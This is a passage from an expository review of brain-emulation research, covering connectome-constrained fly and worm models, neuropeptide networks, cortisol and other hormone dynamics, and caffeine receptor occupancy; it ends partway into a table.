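Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system. They took the connections among 64 types of neuron from connectome data and repeated the pattern across the field of view, which gave 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The wiring does not show how quickly each type of neuron responds, what its resting voltage is or how strong a single synapse is. They found values for these 734 unknowns by training the network to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies.

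Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the network and examined the ten that performed best. Some visual neurons respond when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Together, the ten versions correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types in which physiologists have established it. They also identified T4 and T5, the two families of cells that first detect the direction of motion in the real fly. Networks with the real wiring and random values for the 734 unknown parameters still predicted the brightness preferences correctly, but they did poorly at predicting which cells detect direction.

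Training of this kind can capture some effects of chemistry without representing the chemicals. If a modulator normally doubles the strength of certain synapses, the computer can arrive at the doubled value without any information about the modulator. However, the simulation's constants stay the same whether the fly is resting, walking or hungry. The 50 versions also performed similarly with different settings, much as the lobster circuits of Prinz and colleagues did, so good motion detection does not show that the constants match a real fly's.

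### Connectomes in simulated bodies

Once a model has a body, it is harder to tell what the wiring contributes, because something has to translate between neurons and muscles, and a trained translator can produce most of the behaviour itself. Minnick and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly body through a decoder trained to imitate real flies, and the body walked like a fly. Researchers can also build the fly's own wiring into the controller, as in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026). But Minnick and colleagues point out that after researchers fit the parameters, they can no longer tell how much the wiring explains by itself.

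Minnick and colleagues' own model has no trained part. Simulated odours set the firing of the smell neurons, and the leg motor neurons set how far each leg swings. A hand-written rule then turns the fly towards or away from the side with more odour. The rule takes one number from the network, which they call the valence. It is the balance between the mushroom body's output neurons that favour approach and those that favour avoidance. The mushroom body is the region where flies learn about odours. With the real wiring, the simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources placed behind walls. When they shuffled each neuron's partners but kept its number of connections, the fly reached 18%.

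Muñoz Arias (*The cyborg fly*, 2026) rebuilt this model to find out what produced the navigation. The rebuilt fly reached fewer sources than the original, but the differences between conditions were similar. Muñoz Arias then held the valence at +1, whatever the network did. The table gives the average number of sources reached, out of 32.

| Model | Real wiring | Shuffled wiring | Mushroom-body neurons disabled |
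|---|---|---|---|
| Minnick and colleagues | 30.3 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Muñoz Arias's rebuild | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| The rebuild with valence fixed at +1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

A fly with shuffled wiring navigated as well as one with the real wiring when the valence was fixed. With the turning rule switched off, the fly with the real wiring reached 1.9 sources, the same as a random walk. So the wiring supplies a signal for "approach", and the hand-written rule steers the fly. Minnick and colleagues had found a similar result in a smaller arena, where setting the valence by hand restored approach in flies without a working mushroom body. They say their tests do not show that the connectome computes the turn.

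Muñoz Arias also ran a female and a male fly's wiring in simulated bodies and labelled every engineered part. The model again reduces chemistry to a sign for each neuron, inhibitory if most of its synapses appear to release GABA or glutamate and excitatory otherwise, so a dopamine neuron acts like any other excitatory cell. Both simulated flies extended the proboscis when sugar touched the mouthparts and resisted when something pushed a leg joint. The circuits for single legs could produce a stepping rhythm only after Muñoz Arias replaced individual spikes with smooth firing rates.

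Neither network could stand, walk on six legs or stay upright in the air. A conventional controller handled walking and a trained one handled flying, while neurons in the connectome determined when the simulated fly turned or sped up. Muñoz Arias gives three possible reasons for the failures. The number of synapses may be a poor guide to their strength, the simulated body may move differently from a real fly's, and the model has no neuromodulation, no plasticity and few gap junctions. The experiment can't show which of these is responsible, so the failure to walk is not evidence that walking needs neuromodulators.

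Even the successful results vary between wiring maps. When sugar neurons fire at 200 spikes per second, MN9 fires about 93 times a second in the network of Shiu and colleagues but 1.9 times in that of Minnick and colleagues, which uses the same neuron equations with another fly's wiring. Shiu and colleagues had warned that the absolute firing rates were unlikely to be accurate. While errors of this size remain, a modeller who added a modulator with a modest effect on gain would struggle to tell whether it improved the match with a real fly.

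### Adding dopamine to the fly

The dopamine rule that Minnick and colleagues added to their simulated fly is a version of the three-factor learning rule. It imitates how dopamine neurons in living flies signal punishment, which is by weakening the synapses that drive the fly towards an odour it has recently smelled. Before training, all 20 simulated flies reached the odour source. After six episodes that paired the odour with the punishment signal, the valence had fallen from 1.41 to −0.33, and the flies turned away without reaching the source.

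At first, flies that received the punishment signal without any odour avoided the source afterwards as much as flies that received both, so the model had not learned to link the odour with punishment. In a living fly, an odour activates about 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the mushroom-body neurons that receive odour signals. In the model, 68% were active whether or not there was an odour, so every synapse counted as recently used and dopamine weakened them all.

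Minnick and colleagues traced the excess activity to one class of excitatory neurons earlier in the smell pathway. In real flies, those cells excite their partners largely through gap junctions, which the connectome does not include, and in the model their chemical synapses were fully excitatory. After the researchers reduced these synapses to 15% strength, punishment taught avoidance only when it came with the odour. Adding the modulator was not enough to make the simulated fly learn correctly, because the learning rule depended on fast activity that was wrong in the model.

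Minnick and colleagues imposed the dopamine signal in this experiment instead of having the model's own dopamine neurons produce it. This makes it a scheduled simulation, in which the experimenter decides what counts as punishment. Minnick and colleagues suggest letting the network's dopamine neurons produce the signal, since these neurons also receive feedback from the mushroom body. The result also depends on the turning rule, which converted the learned change in valence into avoidance. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) describes another whole-brain fly model that learns about odours.

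### How signals spread in the worm

The fly tests mostly start with a stimulus and end with a motor neuron. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* covers almost every neuron in the worm's head. Randi and colleagues activated neurons one by one with light in 113 worms and measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, 1,310 of the measured pairs (6%) were functionally connected, meaning that activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. A large share of the pairs directly joined by a synapse or gap junction showed no such connection.

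Randi and colleagues then ran the same experiment in a model based on the connectome, using synapse counts as connection strengths and inferring signs from gene expression. Neuron pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. Across all pairs, however, the predictions fitted the measured sizes worse than guessing the average would have. They next had a computer choose the best strength and sign for every connection, without adding new ones. The fit improved but was still poor.

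To find out how much of the mismatch came from signals outside synapses, the researchers repeated the measurements in 18 mutant worms that lack UNC-31, a protein neurons need to release the contents of dense-core vesicles. These vesicles carry neuropeptides and modulators such as serotonin and dopamine. The mutants still had many functional connections, but fewer than normal worms, and their responses agreed better with the wiring. Removing part of the worm's chemistry made the worm more like the model, which is good evidence that the model lacks this chemistry. Agreement was still poor in the mutants, so the model must lack other things too.

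Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms but not in the mutants, so these neurons may communicate entirely outside synapses. These pairs make up about 4% of the functional connections. The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss pairs that also communicate through synapses. Signals within the 53 pairs travelled about as fast as in other pairs, some in less than a second, so a modeller can't assume that peptides act only slowly.

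Peptides can also reverse the sign of a connection. A temperature-sensing neuron called AFD can inhibit its partner AIY through the fast transmitter glutamate, but its overall effect on AIY is excitatory because it also releases a peptide. A model that took the sign from the fast transmitter alone would wrongly have AFD inhibiting AIY. If the peptide's effect were always the same, the modeller could correct this by changing one constant.

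Randi and colleagues also used the measured responses to simulate the worm's spontaneous activity, which the experiment had not directly measured. The results matched recordings from other worms better than either the synapse counts or the connectome model did. They say this is probably because the measurements include signals that travel outside synapses and replace many assumptions about speed and strength with data. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from each factor, so it is only indirect evidence that adding modulators to a connectome would improve its predictions.

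The worms in these experiments were awake but unable to move around. Their genetic modifications had also made them slower, averaging 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second compared with 0.15 in ordinary worms. Signalling may differ in a freely moving worm.

### The worm's peptide network

The worm's 461 peptide-receptor pairs come from a screen that Isabel Beets and colleagues published in 2023. They tested more than 55,000 combinations in the laboratory, and the peptide activated the receptor in fewer than one in a hundred. The map in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, by Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues, uses only the pairs that worked at low concentrations.

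In the cautious version of the map, a peptide can pass only between neurons whose fibres run in the same bundle. On that assumption, 34% of all possible pairs of neurons have a peptide link, compared with 2.5% that have a chemical synapse. If peptides can travel anywhere within the same body region, the figure is 44%. Only about one peptide link in 20 joins neurons that also share a synapse, but 1,522 of the roughly 2,300 synaptic connections also have a possible peptide link. Adding peptides to a model will therefore change most of its existing connections and create thousands of new ones.

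The neurons of the worm's pharynx, the muscular tube it feeds with, have almost no synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. In the peptide map, however, every type of pharyngeal neuron gets at least 90% of its incoming links from outside the pharynx. Destroying a pair of cells called CAN kills the worm. These cells have many peptide links but no chemical synapses, so a model built from synapses alone would leave them almost isolated.

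The map probably includes some links that never carry a signal. It probably also omits some real links, because the original screen missed some matches between peptides and receptors. For example, *DeorphaNN* lists a receptor, NPR-34, that responded to nothing in that screen, but later experiments found the peptide that activates it.

*Ising dynamics on multilayer networks with heterogeneous layers* (2025) describes an abstract model of 281 worm neurons that combines synapses with links through peptides and monoamines (modulators such as serotonin and dopamine). The average neuron has about 8 synaptic links and about 79 peptide and monoamine links. Despite their number, the peptide and monoamine links typically did not produce large-scale activity by themselves in this model, which suggests that they mainly alter activity that synapses have started. The pairs that Randi and colleagues found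 are exceptions.

### Moving worms and lasting states

Despite these gaps, models of the worm can move realistically. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) presents modWorm, which joins the wiring of the worm's main nervous system to a simulated body. The neurons bend the body, and posture sensors feed back to the neurons. Simple stimuli make the model crawl in a particular direction, and the movement depends on the wiring and on whether each connection excites or inhibits. The base model does not include monoamines or neuropeptides, but the modWorm researchers consider data on them increasingly available to modellers.

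*A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) comes closer to simulating spontaneous behaviour. In its model, more than 100 neurons drive a core of about 15 that control crawling. The researchers set the parameters using recordings of whole-brain activity, and the model reproduced the worm's seemingly random switches between crawling forwards and reversing. The recordings came from animals with their chemistry intact, so the fitted parameters may already include the average effect of the modulators present at the time.

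Worms also have behavioural states that last for minutes. On food, a worm alternates between dwelling, when it moves slowly and stays in one place, and roaming, when it travels quickly across the food. Steven Flavell and colleagues showed in 2013 that serotonin starts and prolongs dwelling, while a neuropeptide called PDF starts and prolongs roaming. When they used light to switch on PDF's usual internal messenger in the cells that respond to PDF, the worms roamed for long periods. Light that acted on the cells that respond to serotonin produced long periods of dwelling. The cells that release and receive the two substances form a network that does not follow the synaptic wiring.

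A simulation with fixed constants could represent a roaming worm or, with different constants, a dwelling one. To switch between the two states as a worm does, the model needs one or more variables that change over minutes and respond to the worm's activity. These could be two variables, for serotonin and PDF, or a single variable for the state if the details of the two substances turn out not to matter.

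### What short tests can and cannot show

Zanichelli and colleagues found in a 2025 report that modellers still largely omit neuromodulation. They rated existing simulations of several animals' brains from 0 to 3 on ten features. None scored highly on all ten, and some features were missing from every simulation. They regard the question of which biological details a faithful emulation needs as central and unresolved, and they say the importance of gap junctions, glial cells, neuromodulators and particular proteins is poorly understood. This caution comes partly from Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the report and helped build the fly-brain model, which did well with very little chemistry.

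The fly models' best results are for behaviour that ends too quickly for most chemical levels to change. In the networks that Muñoz Arias ran, the proboscis began to move between 54 and 306 milliseconds after sugar arrived. In 300 milliseconds, a substance with a time constant of one minute moves 0.5% of the way to a new level, and one with a time constant of one hour moves less than 0.01%. A model with constant chemistry could therefore pass every test of this length even if the animal's chemistry changes greatly over a day. Similar tests for a simulated person would be whether it blinks at a puff of air or grimaces at a bitter taste.

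Such tests miss the effects of hunger, for example. A hungry fly extends its proboscis to sugar, and Shiu and colleagues report that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and some of the cells they contact. The model has no variable for hunger, so it responds to the hundredth drop of sugar exactly as it did to the first. A modeller could imitate a well-fed fly by making the sugar neurons less sensitive, but for the simulated fly to stop eating when it is full, that sensitivity would have to fall as it eats.

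Sleep is harder to reproduce. Every neuron in the fly model of Shiu and colleagues is silent without a stimulus, so the model has no separate states for sleep and waking. In the worm, several neurons linked to sleep and arousal, including AVK and RID, release no classical transmitter or monoamine and are among the best-connected cells in the peptide map. A synaptic model would leave out their main way of influencing other cells. None of these tests includes a direct counterpart to mood. The closest they come to a lasting change in how an animal responds is the worm's roaming and dwelling, which last for minutes.

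Minnick and colleagues propose adding the missing parts to their simulated fly one at a time and scoring each version on the same tests. That would show whether a modulator improves the model's reflexes and its approach to odours. A modulator that didn't change the score might still matter for hunger or sleep, because none of the tests runs long enough for the fly to become full or tired.

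## Hormones and the loop through the body

The fly models have no blood, glands or stomach. In a living animal, the brain controls the release of many hormones into the blood, and those hormones change how the brain works. A simulation probably needs some model of the body if the simulated person is to get hungry, or to stay tense for an hour after an argument.

### How hormones act on neurons

Cortisol, estradiol and other steroid hormones are small and dissolve in fat, so they pass easily from the blood into the brain. Larger hormones such as insulin and leptin either rely on transporters to carry them in or enter at the few places where the brain's blood vessels are leaky. One of these places lies beside the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that controls hunger, thirst and the release of several other hormones.

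Inside a neuron, cortisol binds to a receptor, and the two move into the nucleus and attach to the DNA. This makes some genes more active and others less, which changes how much the cell makes of certain proteins, including ion channels. These effects usually take about an hour to several days. Cortisol can also act within minutes at the cell membrane, without first changing gene activity. In animals, for example, it can quickly make glutamate receptors gather at synapses.

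The speed of an effect determines which changes in the hormone matter to it. Suppose that a hormone's level rises and falls in a smooth wave with period *P*, and that its effect on a neuron follows with time constant *τ*, as in the earlier one-neuron model. The effect then swings by a fraction

1/√(1 + (2π*τ*/*P*)²)

of what it would if it followed the hormone instantly. The table gives this fraction for a pulse every 2.5 hours and for a daily rhythm.

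| Time constant of the effect | Pulse every 2.5 hours | Daily rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 92% | Over 99% |
| 1 hour | 37% | 97% |
| 10 hours | 4% | 36% |
| 1 week | 0.2% | 2% |

A modeller could therefore calculate a neuron's slowest responses from a constant average hormone level, and its fast responses from the individual pulses. The formula assumes that the effect is proportional to the hormone's level. If a gene responds only above some threshold, tall pulses can switch it on even when the average level is below the threshold.

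### The stress axis

The stress axis links the hypothalamus to the pituitary gland just below it and to the adrenal glands on top of the kidneys. It works in four steps:

1. Neurons in the hypothalamus release CRH into small blood vessels that lead to the pituitary. These neurons receive signals from the brain's daily clock, from regions that respond to emotional stress, and from the brainstem, which detects physical problems such as low blood pressure.
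2. CRH makes the pituitary release another hormone, ACTH, into the general circulation.
3. ACTH makes the adrenal glands produce cortisol. They keep no store of it, so this takes some minutes.
4. Cortisol acts on the brain and the rest of the body. It also suppresses the release of ACTH and, to a lesser extent, of CRH.

Cortisol peaks around waking and is lowest around midnight. The adrenals release it in pulses, which are larger in the morning. Rats release a similar hormone, corticosterone, in pulses about every 50 minutes.

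Walker, Terry and Lightman (2010), in *Origin of ultradian pulsatility in the hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal axis*, showed that the pituitary and adrenals could produce these pulses without a pulsing signal from the hypothalamus, which researchers had often assumed was the source. Their model of the two glands held CRH constant and included a delay in the adrenals' response to ACTH. With a delay of 10 minutes and a moderate level of CRH, it produced regular pulses at about the rate seen in rats. Experiments on sheep support this result, since the animals still released cortisol in pulses after surgeons disconnected the hypothalamus from the pituitary.

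Lombard, Upton and colleagues (2026), in *Regulation of ultradian pulsatility and stress responses in the human hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal axis*, fitted a simpler version to blood samples that ten healthy people gave over 24 hours. It has two equations, for ACTH (*A*) and cortisol (*C*):

d*A*/d*t* = *Φ* / (1 + (*C*(*t* − *τ*)/*K*)^*m*) − *aA*

d*C*/d*t* = *αA*^*n* / (*J*^*n* + *A*^*n*) − *cC*

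The first term in each equation is production and the second is clearance. *Φ* is the drive from CRH. *K* is the cortisol level that halves ACTH release, and *J* is the ACTH level at which the adrenals make cortisol at half their maximum rate, *α*. The exponents *m* and *n* set how sharply each gland responds. Here *τ* is the total delay before cortisol affects the pituitary.

Because of the delay, the pituitary responds to an earlier cortisol level, so cortisol keeps rising after it has passed the level at which ACTH should fall, and later drops too far before ACTH recovers. These swings sustain themselves if the correction is strong enough and arrives about half a cycle late. In the model of an average participant, a full cycle takes about 150 minutes, so the correction has to lag by roughly 75 minutes. The delay *τ* accounts for 22 of those minutes, and the rest comes from the time the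 two hormones take to build up and clear.

With very low or very high CRH, both models settle at constant hormone levels. In the equations of Lombard and colleagues, this happens because very low CRH produces too little cortisol to suppress ACTH noticeably, and at very high CRH the adrenals already work at their maximum rate, so a change in ACTH hardly alters cortisol.

The equations may make the origin and timing of the pulses look more certain than they are. *Modeling pulsativity in the hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal hormonal axis* (Churilov and Milton, 2022) describes a rival model in which the pituitary releases ACTH in pulses even without a delay. A 2015 review, *The Importance of Biological Oscillators for Hypothalamic-Pituitary-Adrenal Activity and Tissue Glucocorticoid Response*, gives an interval of 60 to 90 minutes between pulses for mammals, including humans, but Lombard and colleagues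 found human pulses 100 to 250 minutes apart. Seven of their ten participants gave blood only every 20 minutes, which makes short intervals harder to detect.

### Cortisol as a constant, a timetable or a coupled variable

A constant cortisol level is good enough for a short test. Lombard and colleagues found that cortisol follows ACTH by about 14 minutes on average, so an upsetting question would have little effect on cortisol during a ten-minute conversation. Faster signals such as noradrenaline would have to produce the immediate reaction. A constant level wouldn't work over a whole day, however, because no single value is right for both midnight and the early morning.

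A schedule can reproduce cortisol's daily rhythm and pulses, but it can't respond to events, so a simulated person would have the same cortisol level on the day of a funeral as on any other day. Similarly, the sheep with the disconnected hypothalamus kept their cortisol pulses but lost their normal response to stress.

Simulations by Lombard and colleagues suggest that adding a standard surge of cortisol for every stressful event would often give the wrong amount. In their model, the same burst of CRH raised cortisol most around midnight and least at the morning peak. Longer bursts increased the response, but only up to about an hour. These are predictions for an idealised stressor, and the blood samples used to fit the model came from people at rest.

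Coupling the glands to the simulated brain would take very little computation, because it needs only two equations and a record of the last 22 minutes of cortisol. Making the brain release the right amount of CRH is harder. Lombard and colleagues treat CRH as an external input and leave out cortisol's effect on the hypothalamus. In a coupled simulation, the model's hypothalamic neurons would have to respond to bad news as the person's would, and cortisol would then have to act on the right neurons.

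### Trials of cortisol patterns in people

People with primary adrenal insufficiency make little or no cortisol, so they usually take hydrocortisone, which is cortisol as a medicine, on a timetable of two or three doses a day. Many work and lead ordinary lives, although fatigue and trouble concentrating are common. When they fall ill they have to take more, because their bodies cannot make the extra cortisol. A timetable can therefore support a working human mind, as long as someone adjusts it when circumstances change.

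Kalafatakis, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Ultradian rhythmicity of plasma cortisol is necessary for normal emotional and cognitive*, compared three timetables for replacing cortisol in 15 healthy men. They blocked the men's own cortisol production with a drug and gave them 20 milligrams of hydrocortisone a day. Each man followed each timetable for five days, in random order: pulses every three hours, a smooth daily rise and fall, or three daily doses of tablets. Neither the men nor the researchers knew which timetable was in use.

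On the fifth day, the men took a working-memory test in which they compared each item with the one two or three steps earlier. The table gives the average accuracy of the 13 men whose results the researchers analysed.

| Cortisol pattern | Two steps back | Three steps back |
|---|---|---|
| Pulses | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| Smooth | 87.3% | 79.4% |
| Tablets | 85.8% | 80.5% |

Accuracy fell by 7.9 percentage points on the harder test when cortisol was smooth, but did not fall when it came in pulses. In the direct comparison on the harder test, accuracy was 6.6 points higher with pulses than with smooth cortisol, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.3 to 13.5, so the data are compatible with no difference. These results only weakly support the word "necessary" in the paper's title.

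Average mood did not differ between pulsed and smooth cortisol, but *Glucocorticoid ultradian rhythmicity differentially regulates mood and resting state networks* (Kalafatakis, Russell and colleagues, 2021) reported from the same trial that mood followed a different course over the day. The men's mood was best just before midday and then declined on smooth cortisol, whereas it was best in the evening on pulsed cortisol. The natural, pulsed pattern was not better on every measure, since the men felt more vigorous and less distracted in the morning on smooth cortisol.

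Russell, Kalafatakis and colleagues (2023) ran a longer trial, *Ultradian hydrocortisone replacement alters neuronal processing, emotional ambiguity, affect and fatigue*, in 21 people with adrenal insufficiency. It compared hydrocortisone pulses from a pump with ordinary tablets, for six weeks each. The main outcome, accuracy at recognising facial expressions, did not differ, and neither did working memory. But patients reported less mental and physical fatigue on the pump, and by the last week their positive mood was 4.6 points higher on the trial's index. However, three patients who gave frequent blood samples had 17% to 54% more cortisol in their blood over the day on the pump. The benefit may therefore come partly from the extra cortisol or the pump's early-morning rise, and not only from the pulses.

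Together, the trials give better evidence that cortisol's timing affects mood and energy than that it affects reasoning. They can't show what a person would lose if cortisol stopped responding to events, because they compared different cortisol timetables. Experiments that raise cortisol, through stress or with a drug, have found larger effects on memory, which can be helpful or harmful depending on timing. *Effect of cortisol diurnal rhythm on emotional memory in healthy young adults* (2017) summarises earlier findings that cortisol can strengthen the storage of emotional experiences but impair recall and working memory in emotional situations. A modeller therefore can't treat cortisol as simply improving or impairing memory overall.

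### Brain scans across the menstrual cycle

During a typical menstrual cycle, estradiol rises about eightfold and progesterone about eightyfold. Pritschet, Santander and colleagues (2020), in *Functional reorganization of brain networks across the human menstrual cycle*, followed one 23-year-old woman, Pritschet herself, for 30 days in a row. Each day she gave blood and had a ten-minute brain scan while resting. The researchers divided her brain into 415 regions and measured how closely activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together.

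These connections changed with both hormones across much of the brain. Estradiol also tended to change before some networks did, which is consistent with the hormone driving those changes but does not prove it. A year later she repeated the 30 days while taking a contraceptive pill that suppressed progesterone but left her estradiol rhythm largely intact, and the estradiol pattern was similar.

Her behaviour changed much less. She averaged 98% on a daily attention test, with hardly any variation, and none of the mood or lifestyle measures was associated with estradiol. Her attention scores had almost no room to improve, so the test could have missed a small benefit, but it would have shown a substantial decline.

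Mueller, Pritschet and colleagues later reanalysed the cycle data and found that the networks briefly regrouped (*Dynamic community detection reveals transient reorganization of functional brain networks*, 2021). Heller, Güllmar and colleagues used repeated scans to study brain structure in several people (*Hormonal milieu influences whole-brain structural dynamics across the menstrual cycle*, 2025). A 2025 review, *Influence of the HPA Axis on Anxiety-Related Processes*, describes a similar 30-day study of one man, in which activity across most brain networks was more closely coordinated when his cortisol was higher.

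*Menstrual cycle effects on cognitive performance* (Jang, Zhang and Elfenbein, 2025) combined 102 articles with 3,943 participants. It found no robust change across the menstrual cycle in speed or accuracy on tests of attention, memory, intelligence, spatial and verbal ability, and other abilities. Two differences in spatial ability reached statistical significance, but they disappeared in studies that used better methods to determine cycle phase. A smaller study, *Menstrual Cycle and Athletic Status Interact to Influence Symptoms, Mood, and Cognition* (2025), found somewhat better attention around ovulation, though the participants' level of athletic activity mattered more than the phase. The women thought their symptoms impaired their performance, but they scored no worse during menstruation than in other phases.

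Holding estradiol and progesterone constant would therefore probably be adequate for simulating most women's performance on reasoning tests. It would not reproduce the monthly changes in brain activity, so the model would fall short as an emulation even if its answers were right. Some women also have severe mood changes. *Cognition, The Menstrual Cycle, and Premenstrual Disorders* (2020) reports possible problems with planning and self-control in women with the most severe premenstrual disorder, but does not establish whether hormones cause these problems directly or low mood does.

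Measuring hormone levels would not be enough to simulate women with strong premenstrual symptoms. Jang and colleagues cite a study in which these women had the same levels of estrogen and progesterone as women with weak symptoms. Their brains seem to respond differently to the hormones.

### Hunger

Hunger has a much clearer effect on behaviour. AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus promote eating. The stomach hormone ghrelin excites them, and leptin, a hormone from fat cells, inhibits them. In 2011, Scott Sternson's laboratory found that using light to activate only about 800 of these neurons made well-fed mice eat voraciously within minutes.

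A few children are born unable to make leptin, and they are intensely hungry almost all the time. In 1999, Sadaf Farooqi and colleagues reported that daily leptin injections greatly reduced the appetite and weight of a nine-year-old girl with this condition. Her leptin came on a fixed schedule rather than in response to her fat stores, yet it restored much of the normal control of appetite. A model may therefore be able to supply leptin on a schedule, at least while the person's weight is stable.

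A simulation can't set the activity of the AgRP neurons by a fixed timetable. Recordings from mice in 2015 showed that their activity drops within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, before it eats. That is too fast for a change in leptin, so the signal must come from elsewhere in the brain. The simulation would need a slow variable for the body's energy stores and a faster one for the contents of the stomach, both acting on the AgRP neurons, as well as a connection from the senses to those neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that simple models of nutrients and hormones could give a realistic response to hunger and eating. The mouse experiments suggest that the equations for the body could be simple, provided that the model of the hypothalamus is good.

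### Is the body's chemistry simple to model?

Sandberg and Bostrom think body chemistry would be "relatively simple" to model because it involves only 2,000 to 2,500 small molecules and is slow compared with the brain's activity. Researchers would still need to map these molecules, or at least those that enter the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom add that the model would become more complex if it had to include protein interactions (about 650,000 by one estimate).

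Tracking the body's chemical levels would take little computation. Updating 2,500 levels ten times a second takes 25,000 updates a second. Even if the program kept separate levels for each of the brain's 1.4 million cubic millimetres, it would need 35 billion updates a second, which is small compared with the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Protein interactions would also take little computation if the program tracked them once for the whole body. If it had to track all 650,000 in each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, there would be about 560 times as many interactions as synapses.

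However, the number and speed of these compounds are a poor guide to how hard it is to find out what they do. A hormone acts differently on different kinds of cell, and a 2023 atlas of the human brain sorted its cells into more than 3,000 types. If only 50 hormones mattered, there would be more than 150,000 combinations of hormone and cell type, and the effect in each could differ in strength and speed. Many combinations would have no effect, but researchers would have to establish which.

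*Transcriptional and cell type profiles of cortical brain regions* (2023) compared brain scans from people with and without cortisol pulses with maps of gene activity. The regions where the two groups responded differently to emotional faces stood out for genes and cell types involved in inhibition by GABA, including one type of neuron that also makes neuropeptide Y. This evidence is indirect because the scans can't show single cells. Still, a simulation that changed every neuron equally when cortisol rose would probably put the effect in the wrong place.

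Data on people are also scarce. According to *Idiosyncrasy and generalizability of contraceptive- and hormone-related functional connectomes* (2025), only 0.5% of more than 50,000 published human MRI studies deal with sex hormones or other hormonal factors. The body's chemistry may well need less computing power than any other part of a simulated mind, but be among the slower parts to measure.

### How much of the body to simulate

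Sandberg and Bostrom assume that accurate behaviour requires simulating the brain and some parts of the body, but not the whole body. They call this assumption brain-centredness. They still expect long-running human emulations to need a body of some kind, and cite evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement develop problems with thinking and perception within a few days.

In the 1880s, William James and Carl Lange proposed that emotions arise from changes in the body, such as a racing heart. Spinal cord injury offers a partial test of this idea, because it cuts many of the nerve signals between body and brain. If James and Lange were right, people who lose feeling in most of the body should have weaker emotions. In 1966, the psychologist George Hohmann interviewed 25 men with spinal injuries. Many described less intense anger and fear than before, especially those with injuries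 high in the spine. But he relied on their memories from before the injury, and he had no comparison group.

Most later studies did not find such a broad loss. In 1988, Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues compared people who had spinal injuries with other groups and found that the injured people still felt strong emotions, in some cases stronger than before. In 2002, Pilar Cobos and colleagues showed pleasant and unpleasant pictures to patients and uninjured people, and the pictures altered the startle reflex in much the same way in both groups. In 2015, however, Francesca Pistoia and colleagues found that patients had some difficulty judging emotional material, mainly with anger and fear. Signals through the spinal cord may therefore contribute to particular emotions, but people can have strong emotions without most of those signals.

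These patients' brains still receive signals from their bodies. They can move and feel their faces, the vagus nerve connects the brain to the heart and gut without passing through the spinal cord, and hormones reach the brain through the blood. The studies suggest that a simulation could use a rough model of bodily sensation without flattening the person's emotions, but they don't show that it could leave out hormones.

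Movement is harder to reproduce from the brain alone. The spinal cord contains circuits for standing and stepping, and it can learn, so a scan of only the brain would miss some of a person's acquired control over the body. Including the cord would add little to the simulation, since it has only about 13.5 million neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom think that an emulated brain might adapt to a generic cord instead, but that this could take months, during which the simulated body would be essentially paralysed.

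## What drug effects show, and how drugs are simulated

Coffee, alcohol or an anaesthetic can change what a person does within minutes, before the brain's wiring has changed much. A model that reproduces the person's behaviour both with and without the drug therefore has to change something other than the wiring. The effects of a drug are also easier to isolate than those of a menstrual cycle or an illness, because researchers can choose the dose and timing and compare the drug with a placebo.

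Most drugs act on more than one kind of receptor, but a second drug that blocks one of them can help show which matters. LSD binds to several serotonin and dopamine receptors. *Changes in global and thalamic brain connectivity in LSD-induced altered states* describes a trial in which 24 healthy people took a placebo, LSD, or LSD with ketanserin, which blocks a serotonin receptor called 5-HT2A. Ketanserin completely prevented LSD's effects on their experience and brain scans. A modeller can probably represent LSD by its action at the 5-HT2A receptor, at least for those effects.

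### Caffeine and receptor occupancy

Caffeine blocks receptors for adenosine, a substance that builds up around neurons while an animal is awake and makes it sleepy. The strength of the block depends on receptor occupancy, which is the fraction of receptors that a substance occupies at a given moment. Adenosine binds to free receptors at a rate *k*₁[A](1 − *f*) and leaves them at a rate *k*₂*f*, where [A] is its concentration and *f* its occupancy. When the two rates are equal,

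*f* = [A] / ([A] + *K*(A))

*K*(A) is *k*₂/*k*₁, adenosine's binding constant, and equals the concentration at which adenosine occupies half the receptors. If a blocker with concentration [B] and binding constant *K*(B) competes for the same receptors, adenosine's occupancy becomes

*f* = [A] / ([A] + *K*(A) × (1 + [B]/*K*(B)))

Suppose adenosine occupies half its receptors, and a strong coffee then brings caffeine to three times its own binding constant. The term in brackets becomes 4, and adenosine's occupancy falls from 50% to 20%. Caffeine occupies 60% of the receptors, and the remaining 20% are empty. Adenosine would have to rise to four times its earlier level to occupy half the receptors again.

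A model that already includes adenosine can represent this dose by multiplying *K*(A) by 4. Subtracting 30 percentage points from the occupancy would be wrong at other adenosine levels. For example, when adenosine is at a quarter of the original *K*(A), the same dose lowers occupancy from 20% to 6%.

A simpler model might leave out adenosine itself and include only its effect on each neuron's excitability, as a fixed value. If that effect is proportional to receptor occupancy, the modeller can represent caffeine by cutting the value by 60% and holding it constant. This would be adequate for a half-hour test of reaction times, because the body takes about five hours to clear half of its caffeine and would clear only about 7% during the test. However, the change has to be made at the right receptor. In experiments published in 2005, caffeine did not keep mice awake if they lacked the A2A type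 of adenosine receptor, but it still worked in mice that lacked the A1 type.

### Time awake and tolerance

Caffeine and adenosine levels both change over a day. The table assumes that caffeine has a half-life of five hours and that adenosine doubles over ten hours of waking. The adenosine levels are only illustrative.

| Hours after coffee | Adenosine, in multiples of *K*(A) | Caffeine, in multiples of *K*(B) | Adenosine's occupancy without caffeine | With caffeine |
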